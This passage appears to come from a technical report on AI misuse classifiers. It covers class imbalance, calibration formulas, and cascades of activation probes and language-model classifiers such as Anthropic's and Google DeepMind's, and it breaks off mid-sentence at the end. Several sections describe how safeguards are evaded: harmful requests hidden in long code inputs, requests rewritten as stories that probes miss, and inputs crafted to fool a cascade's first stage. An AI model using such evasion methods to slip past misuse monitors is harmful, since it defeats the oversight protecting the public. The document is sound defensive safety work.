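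Classifiers easily learn such shortcuts. Markov and colleagues' filter gave high hate scores to any text containing a "#", probably because many of its hateful examples came from collections of tweets. Some of the filters that CeSIA tested flagged anything in the style of a known attack, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. *False Sense of Security* (2025) examined probes, small classifiers that read the internal activations of an AI model. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the dataset they had trained on, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. The paper concludes that the probes had learned superficial patterns. Differences in how the datasets define harm may explain part of the drop.

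Detectors of machine-written text easily learn a generator's style, but what they learn doesn't carry over well to other text. *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) found that trained detectors excel on familiar text but do much worse on unfamiliar text, and that text from a new generator can defeat them. A misuse classifier that relied on one model's style would presumably be just as brittle.

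The first precaution is to have the same model write both classes, with similar instructions and the same mix of lengths and languages. Sharma and colleagues use one model to write both the harmful and the harmless replies. Harmless examples also need the same translation, paraphrasing and attack styles as harmful ones, or the classifier may learn to treat translated requests as dangerous. The contractors' pool contains only harmless text, none of it from the generator, so the data still lacks harmful text written by people. Red-team records can help fill that gap.

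A team can look for the fault by testing each combination of writer and content separately.

| Test examples | A classifier that learned harm | A classifier that learned style |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, written by the model | Flags | Flags |
| Harmful, written by people | Flags | Misses |
| Harmless, written by the model | Passes | Flags |
| Harmless, written by people | Passes | Passes |

Only the two middle rows tell the classifiers apart, and a careless test set contains neither.

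The next check is to train on examples from one model and test on examples from another, using the same policy and threshold. If recall is 95% on the first model's examples and 60% on the second's, much of the classifier's apparent performance depended on patterns specific to the first model, unless the second set is harder. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) uses this design to detect machine-written text, training on output from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and testing on output from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. A small gap is reassuring but not conclusive, because the classifier may still rely on patterns that language models share and human writing lacks.

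The last check is on real traffic, because a small synthetic test can miss a high false positive rate. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons and tested it on several hundred synthetic prompts. Anthropic reports that it caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly, so just under three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. If there were 500 prompts, about 135 were harmless. A classifier with a false positive rate of 2.2%, which is 44 times the 0.05% in the running example, would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

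After Anthropic deployed the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons in which people were only discussing news from the Middle East. Nobody had thought to include such conversations in the synthetic test. A second system, which summarised flagged conversations together, identified these as discussions of current events.

Real traffic reveals false positives quickly but shows little about recall. Anthropic got some evidence of recall by luck when its own red teamers, unaware that the classifier was running, sent deliberately alarming prompts during routine tests and the classifier flagged them. Other companies could run such a test on purpose by asking people who have never seen the synthetic examples to write the prompts in their own words.

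## Training on very unequal classes and correcting the scores

A team has to decide how many harmless examples to train on for each harmful one. If the training data match live traffic, where at most one exchange in 1,000 is harmful, a classifier can be right almost every time by flagging nothing.

Many teams respond to very unequal classes by rebalancing, or raising the share of positives in the training data. This inflates the classifier's scores, so a score of 0.9 may mean an 8% chance of harm. A formula can often correct the scores, but whether rebalancing improves the classifier is less certain.

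### A shortage of positives and a lopsided ratio

A dataset with 20 positives and 20,000 negatives is much harder to learn from than one with 2,000 positives and 2 million negatives, even though the ratio is the same. If 30% of all misuse requests mention a school project, the share in a random sample of 20 misuse requests will typically be off by about ten percentage points, compared with about one point in a sample of 2,000. Two teams with different samples of 20 could therefore train noticeably different classifiers, a problem statisticians call high variance.

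If a team copies each of its 20 positives 100 times, it has 2,000 positive rows, but the share is still off by ten points. Rebalancing changes the ratio of positives to negatives, but only new positives can add information about misuse.

Class imbalance alone may cause less trouble than people expect. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) argue that it is mainly a problem when people judge a model by its accuracy or flag only cases with a probability above 50%. If a classifier correctly gives an exchange a 2% chance of being harmful, a team that has weighed missed harm against false alarms and set its threshold at 0.1% will flag it.

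### Ways to rebalance and their side effects

The method that needs the least computation is *undersampling*, which drops negatives at random. On the service with 10 million exchanges and 100 harmful ones a day, equal classes would mean keeping 100 harmless exchanges, or one in 100,000. If 1% of harmless traffic concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, only about one of the 100 kept would be on those subjects. The classifier could then separate the classes by recognising technical subjects. In their malware work, Kan and colleagues reduce this danger by preferring to keep the harmless apps with the least certain classifications.

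*Oversampling* keeps all the negatives and repeats the positives. Training takes longer, and the classifier may memorise the wording of a few requests. SMOTE creates variations on the known positives, but it works poorly when each case has many features. Intharah and colleagues cite a finding that, with many features, SMOTE makes the positives less varied and is less effective than undersampling for most classifiers. Of the dataset entries in their survey that gave a size, half had nine or fewer features, while a probe may use thousands of activations.

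Both kinds of oversampling can also make a test unreliable if a team oversamples before setting aside its test data, because copies or near-copies of the test cases end up in the training data. Intharah and colleagues estimate that this mistake occurs in 37% of SMOTE applications.

*Class weights* leave the data alone and increase the penalty for errors on positives. With a weight *w* and a score *s*, the usual training penalty is

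harmful exchange: −*w* × log(*s*)

harmless exchange: −log(1 − *s*)

Giving harmful exchanges a weight of 1,000 makes each one count as much as 1,000 harmless ones. A student's question mislabelled as harmful gets the same weight.

A *balanced ensemble* trains many small models, often decision trees, and averages their scores. Each model is trained on all the positives and a fresh random sample of negatives. With 100 positives and 200 models that each draw 1,000 negatives, the ensemble can learn from up to 200,000 negatives. Showalter and Wu note that this recovers much of the information that undersampling discards. But every model learns from the same 100 positives, so the ensemble can't make up for a shortage of positives.

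### Turning a score back into a probability

Take a group of exchanges that look alike to the classifier, and let *p* be the share that are harmful. The team keeps every harmful exchange and a random fraction *b* of the harmless ones. Among the exchanges it keeps, the harmful share is

*s* = *p* / (*p* + *b* × (1 − *p*))

This is the score that a well-trained classifier will give. Solving for *p* recovers the original probability:

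*p* = *b* × *s* / (*b* × *s* − *s* + 1)

*Adaptive Machine Learning for Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, 2015) derives this version of the formula. If the team keeps 1% of harmless exchanges and the score is 0.9, then *p* = 0.009 / 0.109, or about 0.083. The table also shows the result when the team in the running example balances its classes exactly.

| Score | Probability of harm, *b* = 0.01 | Probability of harm, *b* = 0.00001 |
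|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 0.001% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.009% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 1.0% |

The correction never changes the order of the scores, so a team that only wants the 300 most suspicious cases can skip it. A team that refuses requests above a 0.1% probability of harm needs the correction, because that threshold corresponds to an uncorrected score of 0.09 if the team kept 1% of harmless exchanges for training, and 0.99 if it kept one in 100,000.

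The same formula applies to repeated positives and class weights, with *b* = 1/*w*. The formula is easier to remember in terms of odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. Undersampling multiplies the odds by 1/*b*, and the correction multiplies them by *b*.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues trained models on data from 2,695 women with ovarian tumours, 518 of them malignant. Balancing the classes by undersampling means keeping about 24% of the benign cases, which should make the predicted odds of cancer about 4.2 times too high. In the test data, the rebalanced models' odds were 3.7 to 4.5 times too high.

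The base rate may also change after deployment. The correction then has to compare live traffic with the training data:

corrected odds = odds from the score × (odds of harm in live traffic / odds of harm in training data)

Suppose one exchange in 1,000 was harmful when the team collected its data. After the team drops 99% of the harmless exchanges, about 9% of the training data is harmful, and a score of 0.9 corresponds to an 8.3% chance that an exchange is harmful at the original base rate. For the same score, that chance rises to 48% if the live base rate is 1%, and falls to 0.09% if it is one in 100,000.

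This correction works only if harmful and harmless exchanges still look as they did in the training data and only their proportions have changed. A new kind of attack breaks that assumption. So does keeping hard negatives more often than other harmless exchanges, because no single value of *b* then applies to all of them. When the sampling rates differ in this way, the team can instead weight each harmless exchange by one over its chance of being kept. If it keeps every hard negative and 1% of the other harmless exchanges, each one kept from that 1% counts 100 times.

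SMOTE also changes what the positives look like. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested the correction formula on gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another. With the formula, the *calibration error*, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual rates, rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Liu blames SMOTE's distortion of the positives, but gradient boosting had an error of 0.082 without any rebalancing. Most of the error therefore had another cause, which the formula could not have removed.

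Fitting a correction to held-out real data worked much better, reducing the error to 0.026. The usual methods are *Platt scaling*, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to probabilities, and *isotonic regression*, which fits a stepped curve that never goes down. Both need separate labelled cases, so Liu set aside 30% of the training data for them. Averaged over all the experiments, SMOTE raised AUC, which measures ranking, from 0.850 to 0.867. After Platt scaling it fell to 0.848, a loss that would matter more to a team with very few positives.

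### Whether rebalancing helps strong models

The best evidence for oversampling is a 2019 benchmark, described by Intharah and colleagues, of 85 methods on 104 datasets. SMOTE raised average AUC from 0.857 to 0.900 for one common type of classifier and from 0.812 to 0.881 for decision trees. But the benchmark included none of the strongest methods for tabular data and didn't compare oversampling with adjusting the threshold.

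*To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?* (Elor and Averbuch-Elor, 2022) tested SMOTE and other forms of oversampling on 73 datasets. SMOTE raised the average AUC of a small neural network from 0.67 to 0.80. For CatBoost, the strongest classifier tested, no form of oversampling improved on the original average of 0.889. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, SMOTE raised CatBoost's F1 score from 0.444 to 0.529, but choosing a better threshold without SMOTE raised it to 0.532.

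Intharah and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own tests. SMOTE did better than no rebalancing in 83.5% of comparisons on a measure that depends on the threshold, but in only 49.7% on AUC. On a summary of precision and recall across all thresholds, which suits rare positives better, it did better in 34.3%.

Medical studies have found the same. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found that rebalancing did not improve ranking and made risk estimates far too high. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained a range of models on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. Equalising the classes lowered AUC by 0.002 to 0.01 and made the probabilities less accurate. However, the rarest outcome occurred in 1.85% of cases in those datasets and 1% in van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations, while serious AI misuse may be 1,000 times rarer.

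Card fraud is a closer comparison, and the results there favour undersampling somewhat more. Dal Pozzolo found that undersampling improved the ranking of several classifiers but distorted their probabilities, and that the formula corrected much of the distortion. Showalter and Wu found that undersampling cut the cost of fraud more than SMOTE did. But both studies used the same 492 frauds, from two days in September 2013. On 17 other datasets, Dal Pozzolo found no statistically clear effect on ranking.

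His explanation is that undersampling spreads out the scores of cases with a low probability of fraud, which makes them easier to rank, but also leaves less training data, which makes every score noisier. Which effect is larger depends on the task, so he saw no reason to make the classes exactly equal by default.

Late labels are another reason for caution about oversampling, which adds examples of misuse the team has already confirmed. If attackers have since changed their methods, the added examples will reflect older attacks. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (Awad and Sengar, 2026) compared nine rebalanced classifiers with their ordinary versions on six real data streams, where each classifier could revise its predictions as newer labels arrived. Rebalancing detectably increased the benefit of these revisions in only one of the nine pairs, which used naive Bayes, a simple method that doesn't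 adapt to drift.

That result concerns the benefit of revising predictions, not final performance. A rebalanced classifier had the best final result on four of the six streams, though never by more than 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the six was the same set of card payments, in which a drift detector found only one change. That stream therefore provides little evidence about stale examples of fraud.

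Kan and colleagues' malware results show most clearly how changing the share of malware in the training data affects detection. They trained a detector on Android apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years, always with about 10% malware in the test data.

| Malware in training data | Recall | Precision | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 72% | 2,616 |
| About 10% | 39% | 75% | 3,201 |
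| 55% | 54% | 49% | 12,053 |
| 95% | 75% | 25% | 48,891 |

Training on more malware made the detector flag more often, as a lower threshold would. Kan and colleagues argue that it also changes the shape of the boundary between the classes. They may be right, but each row of the table shows one detector at one threshold, so the table can't separate this effect from that of a lower threshold. Raising the share of malware in training from 10% to 55% barely changed the F1 score, from 0.50 to 0.51. A neural network using the same features did best with 20% malware, which raised its F1 score from 0.49 to 0.53.

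Overall, the evidence favours adjusting the threshold first and rebalancing the classes only if that still helps. A fair test would train classifiers with and without rebalancing, set their thresholds to give the same false positive rate on real traffic, and compare their recall.

### Fine-tuned language models and probes

Almost all this evidence comes from tabular data, whereas a misuse classifier is usually a language model or a probe. The nearest evidence is from image recognition, where Intharah and colleagues describe work that trained a neural network on data in their natural proportions, then retrained only its final classification step on balanced data. The features it learned were at least as good as those learned from balanced data. A probe resembles that final step because it uses features the main model has already learned. Balancing a probe's training data is therefore unlikely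 to do much harm, provided the team corrects the scores.

Fine-tuning a language model adds a practical reason to rebalance, because the model learns from small batches of examples. In batches of 64, about 94% contain nothing harmful if one example in 1,000 is harmful, while almost every batch contains some if the rate is one in ten. A sensible starting point is perhaps ten harmless examples for each harmful one, including plenty of hard negatives. The team can then try a few other ratios. Probes take so little compute to train that a team can use far more harmless traffic, or average 50 probes trained on different samples of it.

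A team that trains on synthetic examples has no value of *b* to put in the formula, because it never dropped anything from a real dataset. It could use the version for a changed base rate, but that version assumes that synthetic attacks look like real ones and that synthetic harmless requests look like ordinary traffic. The nuclear classifier that flagged discussions of the news shows how the second assumption can fail. A score of 0.99 from a classifier trained on synthetic examples means that an exchange looks much more like the synthetic attacks than like the synthetic harmless requests, not that it has a 99% probability of being harmful.

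Real traffic can show how often harmless exchanges get high scores. If the team scores a random million exchanges and wants a false positive rate of 0.05%, it can set the threshold at the 500th highest score. Random sampling error in the resulting rate will usually be less than a tenth of the target. For a stricter rate of 0.002%, only 20 harmless exchanges should score above the threshold. But the sample probably includes about ten harmful exchanges, and seven of them may also score that high. Treating the whole sample as harmless would then overstate the false positive rate by about a third, so reviewers should read the few dozen highest-scoring exchanges to identify the harmful ones.

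Calibration error averaged over all traffic is a poor check on the corrected scores. Suppose the 5,095 exchanges flagged each day at the lenient setting all scored 0.9, although only 1.9% of them are harmful. If every other score were perfect, the average error over 10 million exchanges would still be less than 0.0005. The team should have reviewers label a random sample from each range of high scores. If four out of 200 are harmful, the probability of harm in that range is about 2%, with a plausible range of 0.5% to 5%.

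Where reviewers find too few harmful cases for that, the team can combine real traffic with red-team attacks:

odds of harm = base-rate odds × (share of attacks in this score range / share of harmless traffic in this score range)

Suppose 30% of red-team attacks but only 0.01% of harmless traffic fall in one score range. The odds that an exchange in that range is harmful are then 3,000 times the base-rate odds. The probability of harm is 0.3% if the base rate is one in a million, 2.9% if it is one in 100,000, and 23% if it is one in 10,000. Under the invented costs used earlier, refusal is worthwhile above 0.1% and a ban above 25%, so the service should refuse these exchanges at all three base rates but ban no one. If real attackers are better disguised than the red team and only 3% of their requests fall in this range, the probability at a base rate of one in a million drops to 0.03%, and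 refusal is no longer worthwhile.

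## Combining cheap and expensive classifiers

Checking every exchange with a model as capable as the one that answers it could double the cost of an AI service. Similarly, banks can't have an investigator phone every cardholder, so they run quick automatic checks first and save the slow, expensive ones for the few payments that look suspicious. AI companies now do the same with misuse classifiers.

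### The five layers of a card-fraud system

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe five layers of control in a working card-fraud system.

| Layer | What it uses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | PIN, number of attempts, card status, balance, spending limit | Denies invalid requests within milliseconds |
| Blocking rules | Details of the payment itself | Deny payments that are clearly fraudulent |
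| Scoring rules | The payment and the card's recent history | Give authorised payments a fraud score |
| Learned model | The same information, with many features combined | Estimates the probability of fraud |
| Investigators | The most suspicious payments | Phone cardholders, block cards, write the rules |

Only the first two layers can stop a payment. The other three examine payments the bank has already authorised, and limit the damage by blocking the card before the next fraud. That order suits a bank because it can refund a stolen payment. An AI company can't take back instructions for a weapon, so its learned classifiers have to act before or during the reply.

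### Why hand-written rules survive

A learned model can find patterns across many features that no investigator would write down, but banks still use hand-written rules alongside it. Blocking rules are fast because they don't need the card's history, and investigators write them to raise very few false alarms. Banks' actual rules are confidential, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues give realistic examples. One blocking rule denies internet payments on unsecured websites. One scoring rule gives a fraud score of 0.95 to a payment made less than an hour after another on a different continent.

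Rules are also easy to change. Investigators can add one as soon as they understand a new scam and delete one that causes too many false alarms. They can't edit the learned model, and the bank usually retrains it only at the end of the day, when enough new labels have come in. A rule might need just one confirmed case, which helps considerably when positives are scarce. But rules catch only the kinds of fraud that investigators already know about, and only when a few features are enough to identify it.

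Until an AI company has retrained its classifier, it could use a rule to block an attack prompt that people are copying word for word. A rule would do little against a question that users can reword endlessly, so AI companies have to rely more on learned classifiers than banks do. The layers of defense in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* are the model's trained refusals, classifiers around the model, offline detection, and the disruption of threats.

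Sharma and colleagues measured how much protection each layer added, using a random tenth of the queries from their 2025 red-teaming programme. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with only trained refusals, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with an output classifier as well. Attacks succeeded only 16% of the time even against a model with no safety training, probably because many attackers had changed the question so much that the answer no longer counted as harmful. Trained refusals may therefore help more than the two-point difference suggests.

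### How a cascade divides the work

Sharma and colleagues ran their classifiers on all traffic, which added almost a quarter to the computing cost. A *cascade* runs a cheap classifier on everything and passes only suspicious cases to a costlier one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the cost per exchange as

cost = cost of first stage + share passed on × cost of second stage

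If the first stage uses 0.1% as much compute per exchange as the second and passes on 5% of traffic, the cascade uses 5.1% as much compute as running the second stage on everything. This calculation leaves out harmful exchanges because there are too few to affect it.

Suppose the first stage passes on 5.5% of the service's 10 million daily exchanges, or 550,000, and the second stage flags about 5,000 of those. The system's false positive rate is still 0.05%, even though the second stage can wrongly flag almost 1% of the harmless exchanges it reads. The first stage can be far less precise than the second, because innocent users will rarely notice when their exchanges go to the second stage.

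Recall works the other way. If the first stage catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the cascade catches

0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1%

The second figure equals the second stage's ordinary recall if the two stages make independent errors. Combined recall can't exceed 98%, because the second stage never receives the 2% of positives that the first stage misses.

A team should therefore choose the first threshold for recall and the second for false positives. For an early version of its cascade, Anthropic set the first threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red teaming, and the second to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. Scarce positives make the choice of the first threshold uncertain. A first stage that catches 98 of 100 test attacks could have a true recall anywhere from 93% to 99.8%, even if real attacks resemble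 the test ones.

The first stage can screen for topic and leave detecting misuse to the second. OpenAI's fast classifier, for example, only decides whether a message concerns a sensitive subject, such as biology. A topic classifier should be much easier to train because ordinary biology questions are plentiful. The shortage of confirmed misuse examples then affects only the second stage. The drawback is that harmless biology messages, such as students' homework questions, also go to the expensive model.

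### Probes as a first stage

The first stage that needs the least compute is a probe, which uses activations that the main model has already computed while processing the exchange. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates the compute needed with Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word). Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

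Cunningham and colleagues trained probes to recognise requests about biological weapons. The better probes performed about as well as a separate classifier that cost 2% as much to run as the main model. Retraining only the main model's last layer slightly outperformed a separate classifier that cost 25% as much as the main model. A cascade with a probe or a retrained last layer as its first stage cost less than a tenth as much as its second stage alone, with no significant loss of performance. These savings are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the real costs confidential.

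Another way to improve a probe is to add a short text after the user's input asking the main model to classify the input, and then read the activations at that point. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) found that this consistently improved detection on test sets the probe had not trained on. Processing the added text increases the main model's computation by about 3%, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

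Probes may also need few positives. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained them on one to ten examples of spam. Using 1,750 legitimate emails, rather than one per spam example, raised recall by an average of nine percentage points at a 1% false positive rate. The advantage mostly disappeared with 50 or more positives, and recall on text-message spam fell slightly. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, so a probe for disguised weapons questions would probably need more examples.

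### Anthropic's production cascade

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes how Anthropic built its system in three steps. The company first replaced separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's reply with one *exchange classifier*, which reads the reply together with the request, because a reply that looks harmless on its own can be recognisably harmful in that context. This classifier was harder to get past but cost 50% more to run.

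The second step was a cascade of two language models, the first about a third the size of the second. The first model ran on all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the second. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, though a factor of three came from a newer, more efficient second-stage model. The first model accounted for 77% of the cascade's compute. In the third step, Anthropic replaced it with a probe.

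The probe has to give a score at every token so that the system can stop a harmful reply partway through, but each training label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% during the shared opening, though nothing harmful has happened yet.

Anthropic dealt with this by weighting the training penalty at each token. If *z* is the probe's score at a token, with higher values meaning more likely harm, then

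weight = exp(*z*) / sum of exp(*z*) over all tokens in the exchange

If three tokens score −4, −4 and 2, the last gets 99.5% of the weight. The probe can therefore score the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless with little penalty. In a harmless exchange, a single confident false alarm gets nearly all the weight and incurs a large penalty, which is appropriate because one false alarm is enough to cut off a reply.

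The system also smooths the probe's scores so that one odd token can't trigger a flag. In training, each score is the average over 16 tokens. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, which requires storing only one number. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the probe alone did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The final system therefore uses it to decide which exchanges go to the Haiku classifier, and combines both scores for those exchanges:

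final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −4, the final score is −0.7, so a strongly negative score from the classifier, meaning "harmless", can outweigh a positive score from the probe.

Anthropic tested the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. In this *shadow deployment*, the system recorded its decisions on live traffic without acting on them. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Red teamers found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt than in the earlier versions.

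| System | Relative computing cost | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last system uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier and eight times less than the first cascade. The eightfold saving follows from the compute formula. The first cascade runs a model a third the size of the second stage on all traffic and the second stage on 10%, which takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The last system's probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the total is about 0.055. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at roughly 1% of that used for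 Claude Opus 4 traffic.

The drop in refusals is less clear. Anthropic's announcement reports an 87% reduction, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured in 2025, for a system that protected a different model and covered only chemical weapons. In the 2026 paper, a rebuilt version of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic. The reduction from that baseline is about 32%, and the final system refuses more than either of the two intermediate ones.

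The 0.073% rate is the fairer baseline because it comes from classifiers that covered a similar range of weapons, although the models and periods still differ. Raising the threshold lowers the refusal rate, so these figures mean little without a measure of the attacks caught at the same threshold.

The design has since spread to other kinds of misuse. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation-based classifiers to its defences against cyber abuse. The security company NeuralTrust reports that Claude Opus 5 uses a probe followed by a language model to detect cyber misuse.

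### Google DeepMind's probes for cyber misuse

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The task is hard because attackers' requests closely resemble those of security staff, and even ordinary coding questions. The training data was mostly short prompts, but Gemini accepts inputs of up to about a million tokens. To test the probes on long inputs, the researchers placed harmful requests before, after or between large bodies of code.

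The simplest probe averages its scores over all tokens, and it missed 99% of these attacks. If 50 harmful tokens each score 10 and the other 899,950 each score −1, the average is −0.9994, almost the same as the −1 it would be with no attack. An *attention probe*, which learns how much weight to give each token, still missed 88%.

Kramár and colleagues tried new ways of *pooling*, or combining the token scores into one. Their *MultiMax* probe has several scoring functions and adds up the highest score each one gives to any token, so harmless text can't dilute a harmful passage. But any one of a million tokens can then cause a false alarm, and one version flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. A compromise takes a weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest of those averages. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites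 and tests programs, to search through about 2,500 designs.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Highest running average, from earlier work | 1.7% | 13.6% | 1.01% |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 4.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
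| Gemini 2.5 Flash, given instructions | 6.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

Training an attention probe on long inputs also worked, with only 1.3% of long attacks missed, but made training 22 times as expensive.

None of these classifiers could safely refuse requests by itself on a large service. In the running example, even a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 wrongly refused exchanges a day, and 0.7% would mean 70,000. But all but the first two look usable as a first stage, at least for the kinds of attack in this test.

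Kramár and colleagues' cascade applies two thresholds to the probe's score. It treats a prompt as harmless below the lower threshold and harmful above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This saves more calls to the larger model than Anthropic's design, but the larger model can't correct the probe's most confident false alarms. If harm is very rare on a service, most of the probe's confident alarms may be false, so that service would do better to send them to the larger model too.

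The researchers report that the cascade sent less than 10% of prompts to the larger model and missed fewer attacks than the larger model did alone. The result is promising but uncertain, because the graph behind it shows a combined error, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, and the margins of error are wide. The paper also gives the share of prompts sent to the larger model as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

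The cascade is still vulnerable to determined attackers. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, which people tailor to a particular defence. When a language model rewrote harmful requests as stories, the probe with ten-token averages missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Google has nevertheless used the findings to deploy probes in its public Gemini products.

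### Why different errors help

In a cascade, a second classifier that makes different mistakes from the first can clear many of the harmless exchanges that the first wrongly passed on. A second copy of the same classifier would flag exactly what the first flagged, so it would neither remove false alarms nor find more misuse. Giving the copy a stricter threshold is no better than using one classifier with that threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think that combining classifiers with different mistakes is why some of their cascades slightly outperformed the strongest classifier running alone.

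Different errors also help when a system averages two scores. If both scores have random errors of the same variance, and *ρ* is the correlation between those errors, then

variance of the average's error = variance of one score's error × (1 + *ρ*) / 2

Averaging two identical copies doesn't reduce the variance, because their correlation is 1. Averaging reduces the variance by 10% at a correlation of 0.8 and by 40% at 0.2.

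*Constitutional Classifiers++* found this pattern on its red-team exchanges. The scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier were less correlated than those of two language-model classifiers, even though all three had been trained on similar data. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two language models, and it used less compute. The researchers chose the combination weights on the same attacks they used for testing, which inflates the result, but equal weights worked nearly as well. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' fraud system probably benefited in the same way, since it averaged two classifiers trained on different labels.

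These gains could shrink once attackers probe the system. Cunningham and colleagues warn that an input that reliably fools the first stage never reaches the second. If attackers found a style of request that cut the first stage's recall from 98% to 49%, the cascade would catch only 47% of their requests, even with the second stage unchanged.

As a precaution, a random sample of the exchanges that the first stage cleared can also be sent to the second stage. In the running example, sampling one in 1,000 would send about 9,450 a day and add less than 2% to the second stage's work. With only two harmful exchanges a day getting past the first stage, the sample would reveal one about every 17 months. But if attackers began getting 500 a day past the first stage, it would reveal one about every two days, provided the second stage still recognised 95% of them.

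## Testing on later data at realistic rates of harm

A classifier often does much better in its developers' tests than in use. Developers commonly split one collection of cases at random, train on one part and test on the other, so the test cases closely resemble the training cases. After deployment, the classifier judges later cases from different people, and a much smaller share of them are harmful. Malware researchers have measured how much a test overstates performance when it ignores these differences.

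### Three rules from malware research

Kan and colleagues collected 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. They tested two published detectors that use the same information about each app, such as the permissions it requests. One is a linear model and the other is a neural network. Their main measure was the *F1 score*, which is high only if both precision and recall are high:

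F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A precision of 75% and a recall of 39% give an F1 of 0.51. Kan and colleagues set three rules for a fair test:

1. Every app in the training data must be older than every app in the test data.
2. The malicious and harmless apps must come from the same period.
3. The share of malware in the test data must match the share in real use, which they put at about 10% for Android.

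Most earlier studies broke the first rule by using *cross-validation*. In the ten-fold version, researchers randomly divide the data into ten parts and test on each part after training on the other nine. The table gives F1 scores for different test designs, all with 10% malware. Its first column comes from a 2019 study of 129,728 apps, which Kan and colleagues later extended.

| Test design | Linear model, apps to 2016 | Linear model, apps to 2018 | Neural network, apps to 2018 |
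|---|---|---|---|
| Random cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Test includes apps older than the training data | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| All three rules followed | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Random splitting inflates the score because malware comes in families of similar programs. A random split puts at least one member of almost every family in the training data, but new families keep appearing after a detector is deployed.

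Kan and colleagues never retrained their models during the four years of testing, so the fall from 0.85 to 0.47 exaggerates the loss for a maintained detector. The linear model still averaged about 0.75 in the first three months. The neural network's score of 0.36 is hard to reconcile with its monthly scores, which average 0.49.

Breaking the second rule can raise or lower a score. In the 2019 study it raised the linear model's score from 0.58 to 0.77, probably because the model could tell old apps from new ones by the Android functions they used. In the larger dataset it lowered the score from 0.47 to 0.30. A team therefore can't correct for the mistake by subtracting a few points from the score.

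The third rule matters far more for AI misuse than for Android malware. In the running example, the lenient setting would have an F1 of 0.97 if half the test cases were harmful, but only 0.04 at the service's real rate of one harmful exchange in 100,000.

But a team can't follow the rule literally, because a test set with 100 harmful exchanges would need 10 million exchanges in all. Instead, the team can measure recall on a collection of harmful cases and the false positive rate on real traffic, then combine them with an estimated base rate to estimate precision.

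### Summarising performance over time

To compare detectors that get worse at different speeds, Kan and colleagues score each month separately and calculate the *area under time*. For *N* monthly scores,

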